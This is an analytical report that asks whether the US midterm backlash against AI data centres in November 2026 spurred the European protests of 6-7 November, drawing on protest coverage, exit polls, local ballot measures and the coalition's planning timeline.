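# Did the US midterm backlash against data centres spur the European protests of November 2026?

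## What happened in early November 2026, and what is said to connect the two events?

Americans voted in their midterm elections on 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which data centres were an issue. On 6 and 7 November, campaigners in at least nine European countries protested against the building of large data centres. Several news organisations presented the European protests as the continuation of an American revolt.

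### Data centres, moratoriums and midterms

A data centre is a building full of servers, which are computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Email, bank records and hospital systems have depended on data centres for decades. Their number has suddenly grown because of AI. Training a large model and answering its users' questions takes many thousands of specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and buildings to house them. A data centre's size is usually measured by its power. A 50-megawatt (MW) site can draw up to 50 MW at any moment. A hyperscale data centre is a very large one, usually built or rented by one of the biggest technology companies.

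*Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026), an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, cites a McKinsey estimate that the world will spend €6.25 trillion on data centres by 2030. It puts the EU's capacity at around 9,000MW, less than a quarter of that of the United States. In Europe, the load on the grid is easiest to see in Ireland, where data centres used 23% of metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to official Irish statistics reported by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026).

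The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. According to *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026), governments would designate zones in which a permit may take no longer than 12 months, and data centres there would count as "strategic projects" with faster environmental assessments. The EU was still weighing the proposal in November, so European campaigners had a European proposal to oppose that weekend, regardless of what had happened in the US.

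A moratorium is a legally authorised pause on permits or construction, for a set time or until conditions are met. It is weaker than a ban, though some people who call for a moratorium would welcome a ban.

US midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors. On 3 November 2026 the Republicans, President Donald Trump's party, lost heavily. Several writers, including Turki, count opposition to data centres among the causes.

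Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of more than 100 groups, organised the European protests and called for "days of action" on Friday 6 and Saturday 7 November. *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki, 2026) previewed them on the evening of 4 November, one day after the American vote. The coalition had set its dates and its demand by that evening.

### Amsterdam

Most of the international coverage led with Amsterdam. The developer Pure DC is building a €1 billion, 78MW campus on Plimsollweg, in the west of the city, and has let all of it to Microsoft. The Netherlands banned hyperscale data centres in 2022, and critics' local grievance is that the campus gets round the ban because on paper it is three smaller data centres (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*).

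Reports differ on how much electricity the campus will use. Gore-Langton, citing the newspaper NRC, writes that it will use as much in a year as the whole of Amsterdam. The protest group Geef Tegengas, quoted by Turki, makes the smaller claim that it will use as much as all the city's households combined. A site that drew 78MW continuously would use about 683 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 270,000 homes at an assumed 2,500 kilowatt-hours each. That is roughly consistent with the households claim, but far too little for a whole city with its offices, trams and port.

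Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") is a climate and justice group that uses disruptive protest. The mayor banned the action it had called for Friday 6 November, but activists went ahead. They climbed the fence with ladders and cut a hole in it, according to Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026), a midday report from the Dutch news agency ANP. Riot police used batons and pepper spray on about thirty people who were still outside. Those who got in climbed the scaffolding and a crane, hung a banner and sprayed slogans on the concrete foundations. Nobody was working on the site that day. Dozens of activists had already occupied the site once, in June, five months before the American vote.

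Reports of the crowd's size vary with the time of day and with who is counted as taking part. ANP's reporter saw dozens of people at midday. Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* reports about a hundred. *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray*, on the Dutch opinion site Joop, reports hundreds of activists blockading the construction site and only a few dozen trying to get in. Police arrested more than 200 people, which sets a minimum for the total.

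Some protesters had come for reasons other than data centres. Gore-Langton describes the occupiers as pro-Palestinian activists and notes that Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud and computing software to the Israeli military. Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026) reports chants of "Free, free Palestine" as riot police pushed people back with their shields. Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas combined the causes, telling a local broadcaster that the building would serve only "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide. The biggest confrontation of the two days was therefore partly about Microsoft's customers, a grievance with no obvious link to American voters' concerns about electricity bills.

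By the afternoon, police were telling the occupiers through a megaphone to leave or face arrest. Some left. Police arrested the rest on suspicion of trespass and took them to a cell complex on three city buses.

The final count of arrests was 218. Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026), citing a police spokesperson's statement on Saturday, reports that all 218 were free by that afternoon and that only one had spent the night in a cell. Other reports give less exact figures. The police estimate on Friday evening was 150 to 200, which appears in Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum* (2026) and in an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*. Xinhua, citing the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reported more than 200. Police accused the demonstrators of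 forcing their way in, damaging the site and taking away things that probably came from it. The data centre is filing a complaint for trespass, damage and burglary.

Microsoft replied that it understood the strength of feeling about the project and respected people's right to express it peacefully, but did "not condone any actions that are unlawful" or that endanger anyone. Pure DC asked the people on the site to leave safely and offered to talk about their concerns.

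### Warsaw and Berlin

About 100 people protested in front of the Polish parliament on the same Friday, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. They came from places around Warsaw where developers plan new data centres, and one banner appealed to Prime Minister Donald Tusk about two of the planned centres, 35 metres from people's homes. *Protest przed Sejmem. Nie chcą gigantycznych serwerowni obok domów*, an article in the Polish tabloid Super Express, describes a crowd of residents, trade unionists and environmentalists. Residents of Piaseczno, a town near Warsaw, collected signatures for a pause in permit applications for hyperscale data centres.

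In Berlin, a dozen people protested outside two data-centre campuses on the grounds of a former gasworks in Mariendorf, in the south of the city. The organisers called it Berlin's first protest against data centres and AI. Once complete, the campuses will have more than 100MW of computing capacity, making them larger than the Amsterdam protest's target. Their operators, NTT Data and Virtus, rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The protest's spokesperson, Caro Weber of the group Interventionistische Linke, told Turki that the protesters had picked the afternoon of an open house, which the operating company then cancelled for security reasons.

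On Saturday, more than 130 people attended a conference in Berlin whose title called on them to "connect the resistance". Groups that use blockades and sabotage compared notes with groups that work through local council meetings. The organisers described a movement in its "early stages", which fits with this networking meeting drawing ten times as many people as a picket in the city.

### Dublin and Finland

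The largest single crowd was in Dublin on Saturday 7 November. Conlon (2026), in *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres*, puts it at around two thousand. The broadcaster RTÉ gave the same figure, and a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026), repeated it to readers abroad. Xinhua reported only "hundreds", but two thousand is better supported.

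This was Ireland's first national protest against data centres, according to The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026), and the demonstrators talked mostly about energy bills and a lack of openness. Friends of the Earth Ireland, one of the groups behind the march, relies on research it commissioned with the campaign Beyond Fossil Fuels. That research estimated that the growth of data centres added €715 million to household electricity bills between 2015 and 2023. Czinkóczi (2026), in *Írországban és Finnországban is tüntettek az adatközpontok elszaporodása ellen*, an article for the Hungarian site 444, reports that a €100,000 study commissioned by the Irish government and published in June credited data centres with €22 billion of economic growth since 2010, 17,000 jobs and €2.8 billion in tax. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. On jobs,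 the protesters respond that the country already has more than a hundred data centres and that few people work in them. They also object that the rule requiring new data centres to cover 80% of their electricity demand from renewable sources is too weak.

Finland's protests got less attention than those in Dublin or Amsterdam but probably drew more people than either. *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (Laakkonen, 2026), a report for the news agency STT, gives the Helsinki turnout as about 1,500 according to the organisers and about 1,300 at the peak according to the police. The march went from the railway square past Google's office to parliament. An organiser estimated that about 500 people turned out in Tampere and 150 in Oulu, and there were further protests in Turku, Jyväskylä and smaller towns. *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssidatakeskuksia vastaan* (2026),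 in the left-wing Finnish paper Tiedonantaja, gives the organisers' total for the country as about 3,000.

The Finnish organisers were the youth wing of the nature league Luontoliitto, a citizens' initiative on data centres, a forest campaign, the local Extinction Rebellion, a union of conscientious objectors, and Friends of the Earth. Sommer Ackerman of Luontoliitto told STT that people read about data centres in the news every day and were frustrated and angry because nobody had asked them anything.

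### London and the rest

There is less information about protests elsewhere. Turki lists London and Vienna among the cities where activists took to the streets on Friday but gives no numbers. Czinkóczi mentions smaller protests in central Bristol and on Zagreb's main square. A Bloomberg photograph shows demonstrators gathered at a Microsoft data centre near Køge, Denmark, on the Saturday.

The total number of actions depends on what is counted. Tom's Hardware reported 85 targeted actions across Europe in a headline on Friday. The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026), published the same day, reported almost 100 protests in 16 countries, while the organisers' own figure, reported by KSL, was 15 countries. Four days later, Turki wrote of "a dozen" actions in European cities.

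The high figures were published before most of the events took place and describe what was planned. The programme was loosely defined, and 85 overstates the number of marches. The events list that Stop Dirty Data Centres published included an online action by a Spanish-speaking artists' group and an evening of workshops and round tables in a Paris circus venue on 5 November, the day before the days of action began. Third parties supplied the entries, and the coalition disclaimed responsibility for mistakes in them.

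"A dozen", though, is too low. Press reports place protests in Amsterdam, Warsaw, Berlin, London, Vienna, Dublin, Helsinki, Tampere, Turku, Oulu, Jyväskylä, Køge, Bristol and Zagreb. That is fourteen towns in nine countries, not counting the smaller Finnish ones. The defensible range is from fourteen protests to fewer than a hundred events of all kinds.

Turnout was modest for protests across a continent. The available figures add up to about 5,500 people, more than half of them in Finland. That total uses the organisers' figure for Finland and, for Amsterdam, counts only the people arrested. On 10 October, more than 1,000 people and some 40 local committees had already met in Milan for what its organisers called Italy's first national demonstration against data centres.

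### The common demand

The groups all demanded an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. Stop Dirty Data Centres wants it at local, national and European level until people "have democratically decided what is needed" for AI and data centres to serve the public. Turki says this means a pause until governments have dealt with the social and environmental concerns, and clear rules, with public participation, on whether and how to build after that.

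The protesters share one demand but disagree a good deal about the reasons for it and how far to go. The coalition lists nine kinds of grievance: lost green space and noise, poor job creation, housing and energy bills, climate and water, the political power of technology companies, mental health, surveillance, military use, and the mining and waste behind the hardware. A resident of Piaseczno and a member of Geef Tegengas could both sign that list while caring about different items on it.

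They might not want the same pause either. The marchers in Finland asked for a freeze until regulation catches up. Friends of the Earth Ireland wants a halt to new sites and firm limits on expanding existing ones. Timmer, in Amsterdam, does not want the Microsoft building to exist. Max Schulze, who directs the Dutch digital-rights group Leitmotiv, doubts that any more data centres are needed, arguing that those in Germany use only 35% of their capacity and those in the Netherlands about 30%. But Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society, who was at the Berlin conference, told Turki that Europe has to build data centres to keep its sovereignty, though it should do so more carefully and with a clear idea of what they are for.

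The groups also differ in their methods. Stop Dirty Data Centres says it is committed to non-violence. At its best-known event of the weekend, people cut through a fence, and police alleged theft.

### The claimed link, and three meanings of "spur"

The claim is that American opposition to data centres, having shown its strength in the midterms on 3 November, set off or strengthened the European protests later that week. *Bunt przeciw centrom danych wpłynął na wybory w USA* (2026), in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, says in its headline that the revolt influenced the American elections, but its opening says only that it may have done, and that the opposition may now reach Poland. Euronews' *Protesters across Europe to call for freeze on energy-hungry data centres* (2026) says in its subtitle that campaigners are bringing the backlash to Europe "after US midterms".

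"Spur" can mean three things in that claim, and each would leave different traces.

- *Trigger*: the American vote caused campaigners to hold the European protests. A message from an organiser, written on 4 November or later, that proposed the protests because of the result would support this.
- *Model*: the American movement supplied tactics, arguments or confidence. European organisers who name an American campaign as the one they learned from would support this, and Weber came close in Berlin when she hoped for a movement like the one in the United States.
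- *Amplifier*: the American result brought protests already in preparation more people, more coverage or more political weight. A jump in sign-ups for the Dublin march between 3 and 7 November would support this.

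## Did opposition to data centres affect the US midterm elections?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the next morning in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) wrote that the party might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. By some measures it was the Democrats' best result since Watergate. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) counts at least five governorships that they took from the Republicans: Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio.

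The Democrats won by so much that one issue is unlikely to have decided who controls Congress. Hashim's provisional count puts them 43 seats above the 218 needed for a House majority and five above the 51 they need in the Senate, where the Republican vice president breaks ties. Data centres would have to account for at least 44 House seats to have decided control of the House, or six Senate seats to have decided control of the Senate. The articles that credit data centres with Democratic wins name a handful of races, so it is more plausible that the issue decided some of those or made the landslide a little bigger.

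### What voters told pollsters

Lundry, who built an online tracker of local data-centre votes, reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) that 56% of voters in NBC News's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Two other large surveys had roughly similar results. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called them crucial. That poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

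These are high numbers for an issue that barely existed at the previous election. But voters in the NBC poll gave many other issues at least as much weight. Lundry reports that 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With AI and data centres at 56%, the five figures sum to 382%, so the average voter, who did not have to choose between issues, gave nearly four of the five that much weight.

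Few voters chose data centres when pollsters asked for their single most important issue. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, cites an October NBC poll in which 3% of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. The polling firm TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters at the end of October for the most important issue in their vote, and 3% chose data centres, which came 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an obvious interest in a low number, but NBC had no such sponsor and got the same result.

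TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps interpret the exit polls. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the "how much" question only to people who said yes. Only 33% of that whole half reported an influence. The 24-point gap comes from the wording alone. NBC asked voters to grade the issue on a scale, which is closer to TrueDot's first version, and got almost the same result, 56%. NBC's figure is therefore probably near the top of the plausible range.

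NBC also grouped "AI and data centres" in one answer, so a parent worried about chatbots, a programmer worried about work and a farmer living next to a building site could all have called them a major factor.

Opposition to data centres themselves is easier to measure, and it is broad. In the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. Lundry gives the breakdown as 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. CBS News concludes that this opposition benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents of data centres voted for them. But it also reports that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

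The basic problem with using exit polls to explain the result is that their questions about importance do not show whether an issue changed anyone's vote. Data centres changed a vote only if they led someone to vote Democratic who would otherwise have voted Republican or stayed at home, or led a Republican to stay at home. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centres and a Republican who switched because of a nearby substation would both appear in the polls as concerned voters who voted Democratic.

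### What 56, 64 and 34 mean

Rzeczpospolita reports the NBC figure as 56% of voters for whom AI and data centres were "key", and adds that the share was 64% among Democratic supporters and 34% among Republican voters. "Key" is too strong, since more than half of the 56% said "major" rather than "crucial". The party figures are more seriously flawed.

Suppose that they are what the newspaper says they are, the shares within each party. Let *x* be the Democrats' part of the two-party vote. The overall figure is then the weighted average of the two shares:

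64*x* + 34(1 − *x*) = 56

This gives *x* = 22/30, or about 73%. The Democrats did very well, but their share of the vote was nowhere near that. Including independents doesn't make the reading plausible either. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up a third of voters, 70% of independents would have to call the issue crucial or major to bring the average to 56%. That would make independents more worried than Democrats, but in the CBS poll they were less opposed to data centres.

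The other reading is that, of the voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, 64% voted for a Democrat and 34% for a Republican. These add up to 98%, which leaves 2% for other candidates and people who did not answer. Exit-poll tables usually take this form, with the answers to a question down the side and the vote across the top. Knox (2026) writes in the Washington Examiner article *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that the NBC poll showed voters preferring Democrats on every issue except immigration, which would fit a table of that kind. Knox's description does not prove this reading, but the arithmetic makes it much more likely than the first.

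The two readings imply different things about Republican voters. If, for illustration, Democrats won 54% of the national House vote and Republicans 44%, the second reading implies that about 66% of Democratic voters and 43% of Republican voters called the issue crucial or major. Those Republicans would have thought AI and data centres mattered a lot and voted Republican anyway. The concerned voters would also be ten points more Democratic than the whole electorate, though that might only show that Democrats worry more about the issue.

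The same caution applies to a poll that the campaign group Climate Power publicised later in the month. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that this poll, by Hart Research, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on the subject. Voters also preferred the Democrats on nearly every issue that year, so their lead on this one is weak evidence about data centres in particular.

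### Candidates who ran against data centres

The case for an electoral effect looks better in some individual races, probably most of all in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat the sitting Republican senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centres in a memo as an anchor around Husted's neck. Lundry reports both the advertisements and the memo.

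The margin was five points, so the race would have been a tie if 2.5% of voters had switched sides. That is less than the 3% of voters nationally who named data centres as their top issue. Some such voters would have backed Brown anyway, so the issue probably did not account for the whole margin, but it could have accounted for a good part of it in a state with so many disputed projects.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after calling for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. In the Tech Policy Press article *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) describes the issue as prominent throughout the Democratic ticket there. James Talarico, who won the Senate seat, wanted to end the sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Texas also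 elected its first Democratic agriculture commissioner in 40 years, a vocal supporter of communities fighting data-centre projects. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters connected the tax breaks with school closures because the state had billions for data centres but no money for schools.

The contest most directly connected to data centres was in Georgia, where voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies. Democrats won two seats in special elections in 2025, after a campaign in which the effect of data centres on electricity bills was a contentious issue. In November 2026 they kept both seats and won a third, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996. The state's new governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause in data centre construction.

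*Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), an article for The Intercept, interprets the midterms as a resounding defeat for the data centre industry. It says that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas all promised moratoriums, and that critics of data centres flipped congressional districts in Ohio and South Carolina. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), an Associated Press story, is more careful about the three governors. It says that "hard-line stances" on data centres were part of their platforms and that their states are hot spots for construction.

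Other conditions also favoured these candidates. Garofalo, whose headline gives the data-centre revolt a lot of credit, begins by saying that no single thing decides an election, and lists high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on petrol prices, and American voters' habit of punishing the president's party at midterms. Democrats also took governorships in Iowa and Nevada, which are not among the three hot spots that PBS News names. If a party gains ground almost everywhere, its gains in places with data-centre disputes need no special explanation unless they are larger than its gains elsewhere.

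Reason, citing an analysis posted on X, reports that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Before the vote, campaign staff from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason argues that Republicans had turned against data centres as well, so a Democrat could not stand out by opposing them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (August 2026) gives this explanation some support, describing candidates of both parties running advertisements against data centres and accusing their opponents of indifference. Alternatively, Democrats in harder seats may have been more willing to try the message, in which case the difference reflects the seats and not the advertisements. Either way, the comparison does not support the idea that running against data centres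 won Democrats extra votes.

### El-Sayed, Lawrence, Kiros and Rutinel

Rzeczpospolita names four winners as evidence of the movement's political strength: Abdul El-Sayed and Will Lawrence in Michigan, and Melat Kiros and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. It says opponents of AI supported them, which is less specific than "opponents of data centres", and it does not say what any of the four proposed to do about data centres.

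El-Sayed won Michigan's open Senate seat after a campaign that tied data centres to the cost of living. One of his last stops was in Ypsilanti Township, where residents are fighting a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Ruddock, El-Sayed told local reporters that he supported a local moratorium and also wanted federal regulation. The seat was competitive, since Trump had narrowly carried Michigan in 2024, but a Democrat already held it, so El-Sayed's win did not add to the party's gains.

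The other three were candidates for the House. Kiros stood in Denver, which is safely Democratic, so the decisive contest was the party's primary, months before November. Lawrence and Rutinel stood in Michigan's 7th and Colorado's 8th, two of the country's closest districts, which Republicans had won in 2024 by less than four points and less than one point respectively. Democrats were having their best night in decades and would have expected to win both seats, whatever their candidates thought of data centres. But the four victories do show that a candidate could have the support of AI's opponents and still win, including in a swing seat.

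### Local ballot measures

The evidence is much clearer where voters decided on data centres directly. Lundry tracked 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Other counts differ slightly because they define a data-centre measure differently. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, counted 41 measures, including one in Kansas on battery storage, and the restricting side won 40.

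In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for a data centre. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot, and voters overturned them by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Ashville, also in Ohio, voters rejected the village's agreement with the company EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant by a similar margin. Conserve Ohio, a campaign with supporters from both parties, helped ten towns and villages in the state add restrictions to their charters, and Ruddock reports that all ten votes succeeded.

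Larger places voted the same way. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots backed restrictions. In Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000 people, 83% voted to lock in an existing ban, with some ballots still uncounted.

The more directly a measure asked about data centres, the worse they did, as Lundry's averages show:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
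|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power, mostly 25MW | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for data centres seeking a tax break, and passed with 87%. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centres. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, a measure to adopt zoning passed with just 53%, although zoning was the only way for residents to get a say over a data centre planned at an old power plant. Some who voted against it may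 have disliked zoning itself.

The restricting side's 73% is close to the 76% of voters in the national exit polls who would oppose a data centre in their own community. So although measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, the local votes seem typical of American opinion on a nearby data centre.

These results are much weaker evidence about the elections for Congress. About 260,000 votes is roughly 0.2% of a midterm electorate of more than 100 million. More importantly, a ballot measure lets people reject a data centre without changing parties. A measure can't win 88% of a county's vote without support from both Democrats and Republicans, and those Republicans could vote to restrict data centres and still choose a Republican for Congress on the same ballot.

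### The $700 million claim

After the election, Phil Aroneanu wrote on X that Big Tech had spent more than $700 million supporting candidates, and that Americans had voted for people who campaigned against its executives. Aroneanu is a climate activist who co-founded the campaign group 350.org and belongs to the Irreplaceable Action Fund, which opposes the uncontrolled development of AI. Rzeczpospolita repeats the $700 million figure. Turki writes, also without a source, that the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to support Republican campaigns.

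The best available count is far lower, though it covers less. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, uses federal filings up to 6 November to total the spending of super PACs that focus on AI. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. The AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, of which only $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million came from committees that want stricter safety rules or attack the power of technology companies.

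Aroneanu's figure is therefore about ten times the total for AI-focused super PACs and 25 times the industry's part of it. The final filings, due on 3 December, may raise Gage's total. The $700 million could still be correct, but only if it includes other kinds of money, such as donations to party committees and candidates from technology executives, investors and companies with interests well beyond AI. A count that broad would be a poor measure of spending to defend data centres. Aroneanu also gives no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as a campaigner's claim.

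Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, spent money backing both Democrats and Republicans, through a separate committee for each party. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million jointly with Anna Brockman.

The industry seems to have got little for its money. Chow's Time article, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), says that the pro-AI committees struggled to turn their spending into victories. Gage reports that two committees critical of the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted eleven candidates and that all eleven lost. That record is impressive, but in a landslide some of those candidates might have lost anyway. In Gage's count, the industry's critics also outspent the industry, so the claim that voters overcame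 heavy corporate spending depends on the larger, undocumented figure for industry spending.

### The protests of 20 October

Two weeks before the election, thousands of people demonstrated at more than 50 places in the United States, including university campuses, to demand a freeze on AI development. Rzeczpospolita writes that "the same movement" then showed its strength at the polls. This treats the campaign for an AI freeze and the opposition to data centres as one movement, though they overlap only in part.

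The demonstrators of 20 October objected to AI itself. The Irreplaceable Action Fund says that young people went into the election afraid of AI, the billionaires who build it and the politicians who accept it. The newspaper supports this claim with a Pew Research Center survey, in which the share of 18-to-34-year-olds more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% to 55% in two years.

The people who overturned the Wilmington rezonings did not need to hold any view about AI. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% chose harm from AI and 15% chose strain on the grid. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by four survey researchers who work on the University of Massachusetts poll, reports that 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage when asked to explain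 their opposition in their own words, and 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise. The two surveys ranked the worries differently and let people answer in different ways, so the order is uncertain, but most of the leading worries in both would apply to any large building that used as much power and water.

The local votes are therefore poor evidence of a mass movement against AI. The campus protests are also little help in understanding why a township in Ohio votes for a ban, though some people surely belong to both groups.

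### Was it a data-centre election?

Hashim thinks it was not an AI election. In Hashim's view, AI played a role but determined how people voted only in some local contests and in the direct votes on data centres. In a follow-up two days later, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) gave AI slightly more weight. They wrote that it probably touched on issues that did determine votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

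Reason disagrees in its headline but ends up close to this position. It calls the vote a data-centre election, citing the exit polls and the local measures, but also says it would be silly to attribute such a lopsided result to one issue, because Trump and the Republicans were unpopular on almost everything. Its better argument is that people worry about data centres mainly because of electricity prices, so opposition to them adds to a more general anger about the cost of living. Lundry puts it the other way round, saying that the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of it voters could see and vote against, for example by rejecting a 200-acre campus next to a housing estate.

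The exit polls fit Lundry's account well. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad voted Democratic, as did people whose finances had got worse over two years. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, an analysis for CNN (Edwards-Levy, 2026), describes a coalition whose members opposed Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most. If electricity bills are part of the cost of living, though, it may be hard to say how many votes data centres moved on their own, because someone who blames a data centre for a higher bill is voting on both issues.

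The researchers in Massachusetts come closest to making a political science case that opposition to data centres affected the election. They argue that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centres are related, and that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed to their poor showing". Their article's headline omits the "may". Their evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The survey can measure attitudes, but it cannot show that anyone changed their vote in November. A better test would be whether the swing to the Democrats was larger in places with disputed projects than in similar places without them.

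Candidates of both parties were running advertisements against data centres by August, as Brookings noted. That is another reason to doubt that the issue moved many votes from one party to the other.

Opposition to data centres probably helped the Democrats somewhat, most plausibly in Ohio and Georgia's utility elections, but nothing suggests it decided who controls Congress. Rzeczpospolita's claim that the revolt may have affected the result is defensible, but its headline goes further than the evidence, as does Turki's flat statement that the revolt contributed to heavy Republican losses. The industry could be affected either way. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, and reports that on the morning after the vote Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

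## Were the European protests planned before the American vote?

Yes, the protests were planned at least 13 days before the American vote, and probably more than a month before it. A copy of the Stop Dirty Data Centres website from 21 October 2026 gives the protest dates, 6 and 7 November, and the demand for an immediate moratorium on large data centres. By then the site had versions in six languages, showed its slogan in eight more, and listed events that local groups had sent in.

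The coalition was probably distributing publicity by the start of October. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026), the web page inviting people to the Dublin march, uses one of the coalition's graphics, which is stored in a folder for October 2026. The file's name begins with ten digits that correspond to 2 October if they are a standard computer timestamp. The file name is weak evidence for the exact day, but the month is fairly certain.

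The size of the programme also suggests that planning began well before the American vote. Owen Espley of the British environmental charity Global Action Plan, who helps coordinate the coalition, told Jahangir (2026), in *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*, that it had 85 actions planned by 5 November, two days after the election.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before the US vote |
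|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February | British days of action called "Stop Dirty Data Centres" | 249 |
| 4 June | March in London under the same name | 152 |
| 28 July | Four campaigners publish a case for a Europe-wide moratorium | 98 |
| About 2 October | Coalition graphic for the November protests in use | 32 |
| 10 October | First national demonstration in Italy | 24 |
| 21 October | Coalition's site gives the November dates and the demand | 13 |

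### Why that weekend?

The coalition's call gives no reason for choosing 6 and 7 November. It doesn't mention the American election, that month's UN climate summit or any particular EU decision.

Several European events would have been sensible reasons to protest in early November, but no organiser has named any of them as the reason. The European Commission's *Call for Partner Events* (2026) announced a European AI Innovation Month from 14 October to 17 November, run with the Irish government, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. Jahangir opened the interview with the organisers by mentioning it. There may have been an Irish reason too, since the magazine Hot Press tagged its notice of the Dublin march, *Major protest to take place in Dublin* (Casey, 2026), "international AI summit". The EU's tender for very large AI computing sites was due to close on 12 November,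 and the German parliament was to vote on its energy-efficiency law that month.

With so many events around the same date, an overlap with any one of them, including the American election, proves little. By late July, the Chesapeake Climate Action Network (2026) was advertising a conference against data centres in Baltimore for Saturday 7 November, the same day as the European protests. Nothing connects the two events, and their organisers seem to have picked the date independently.

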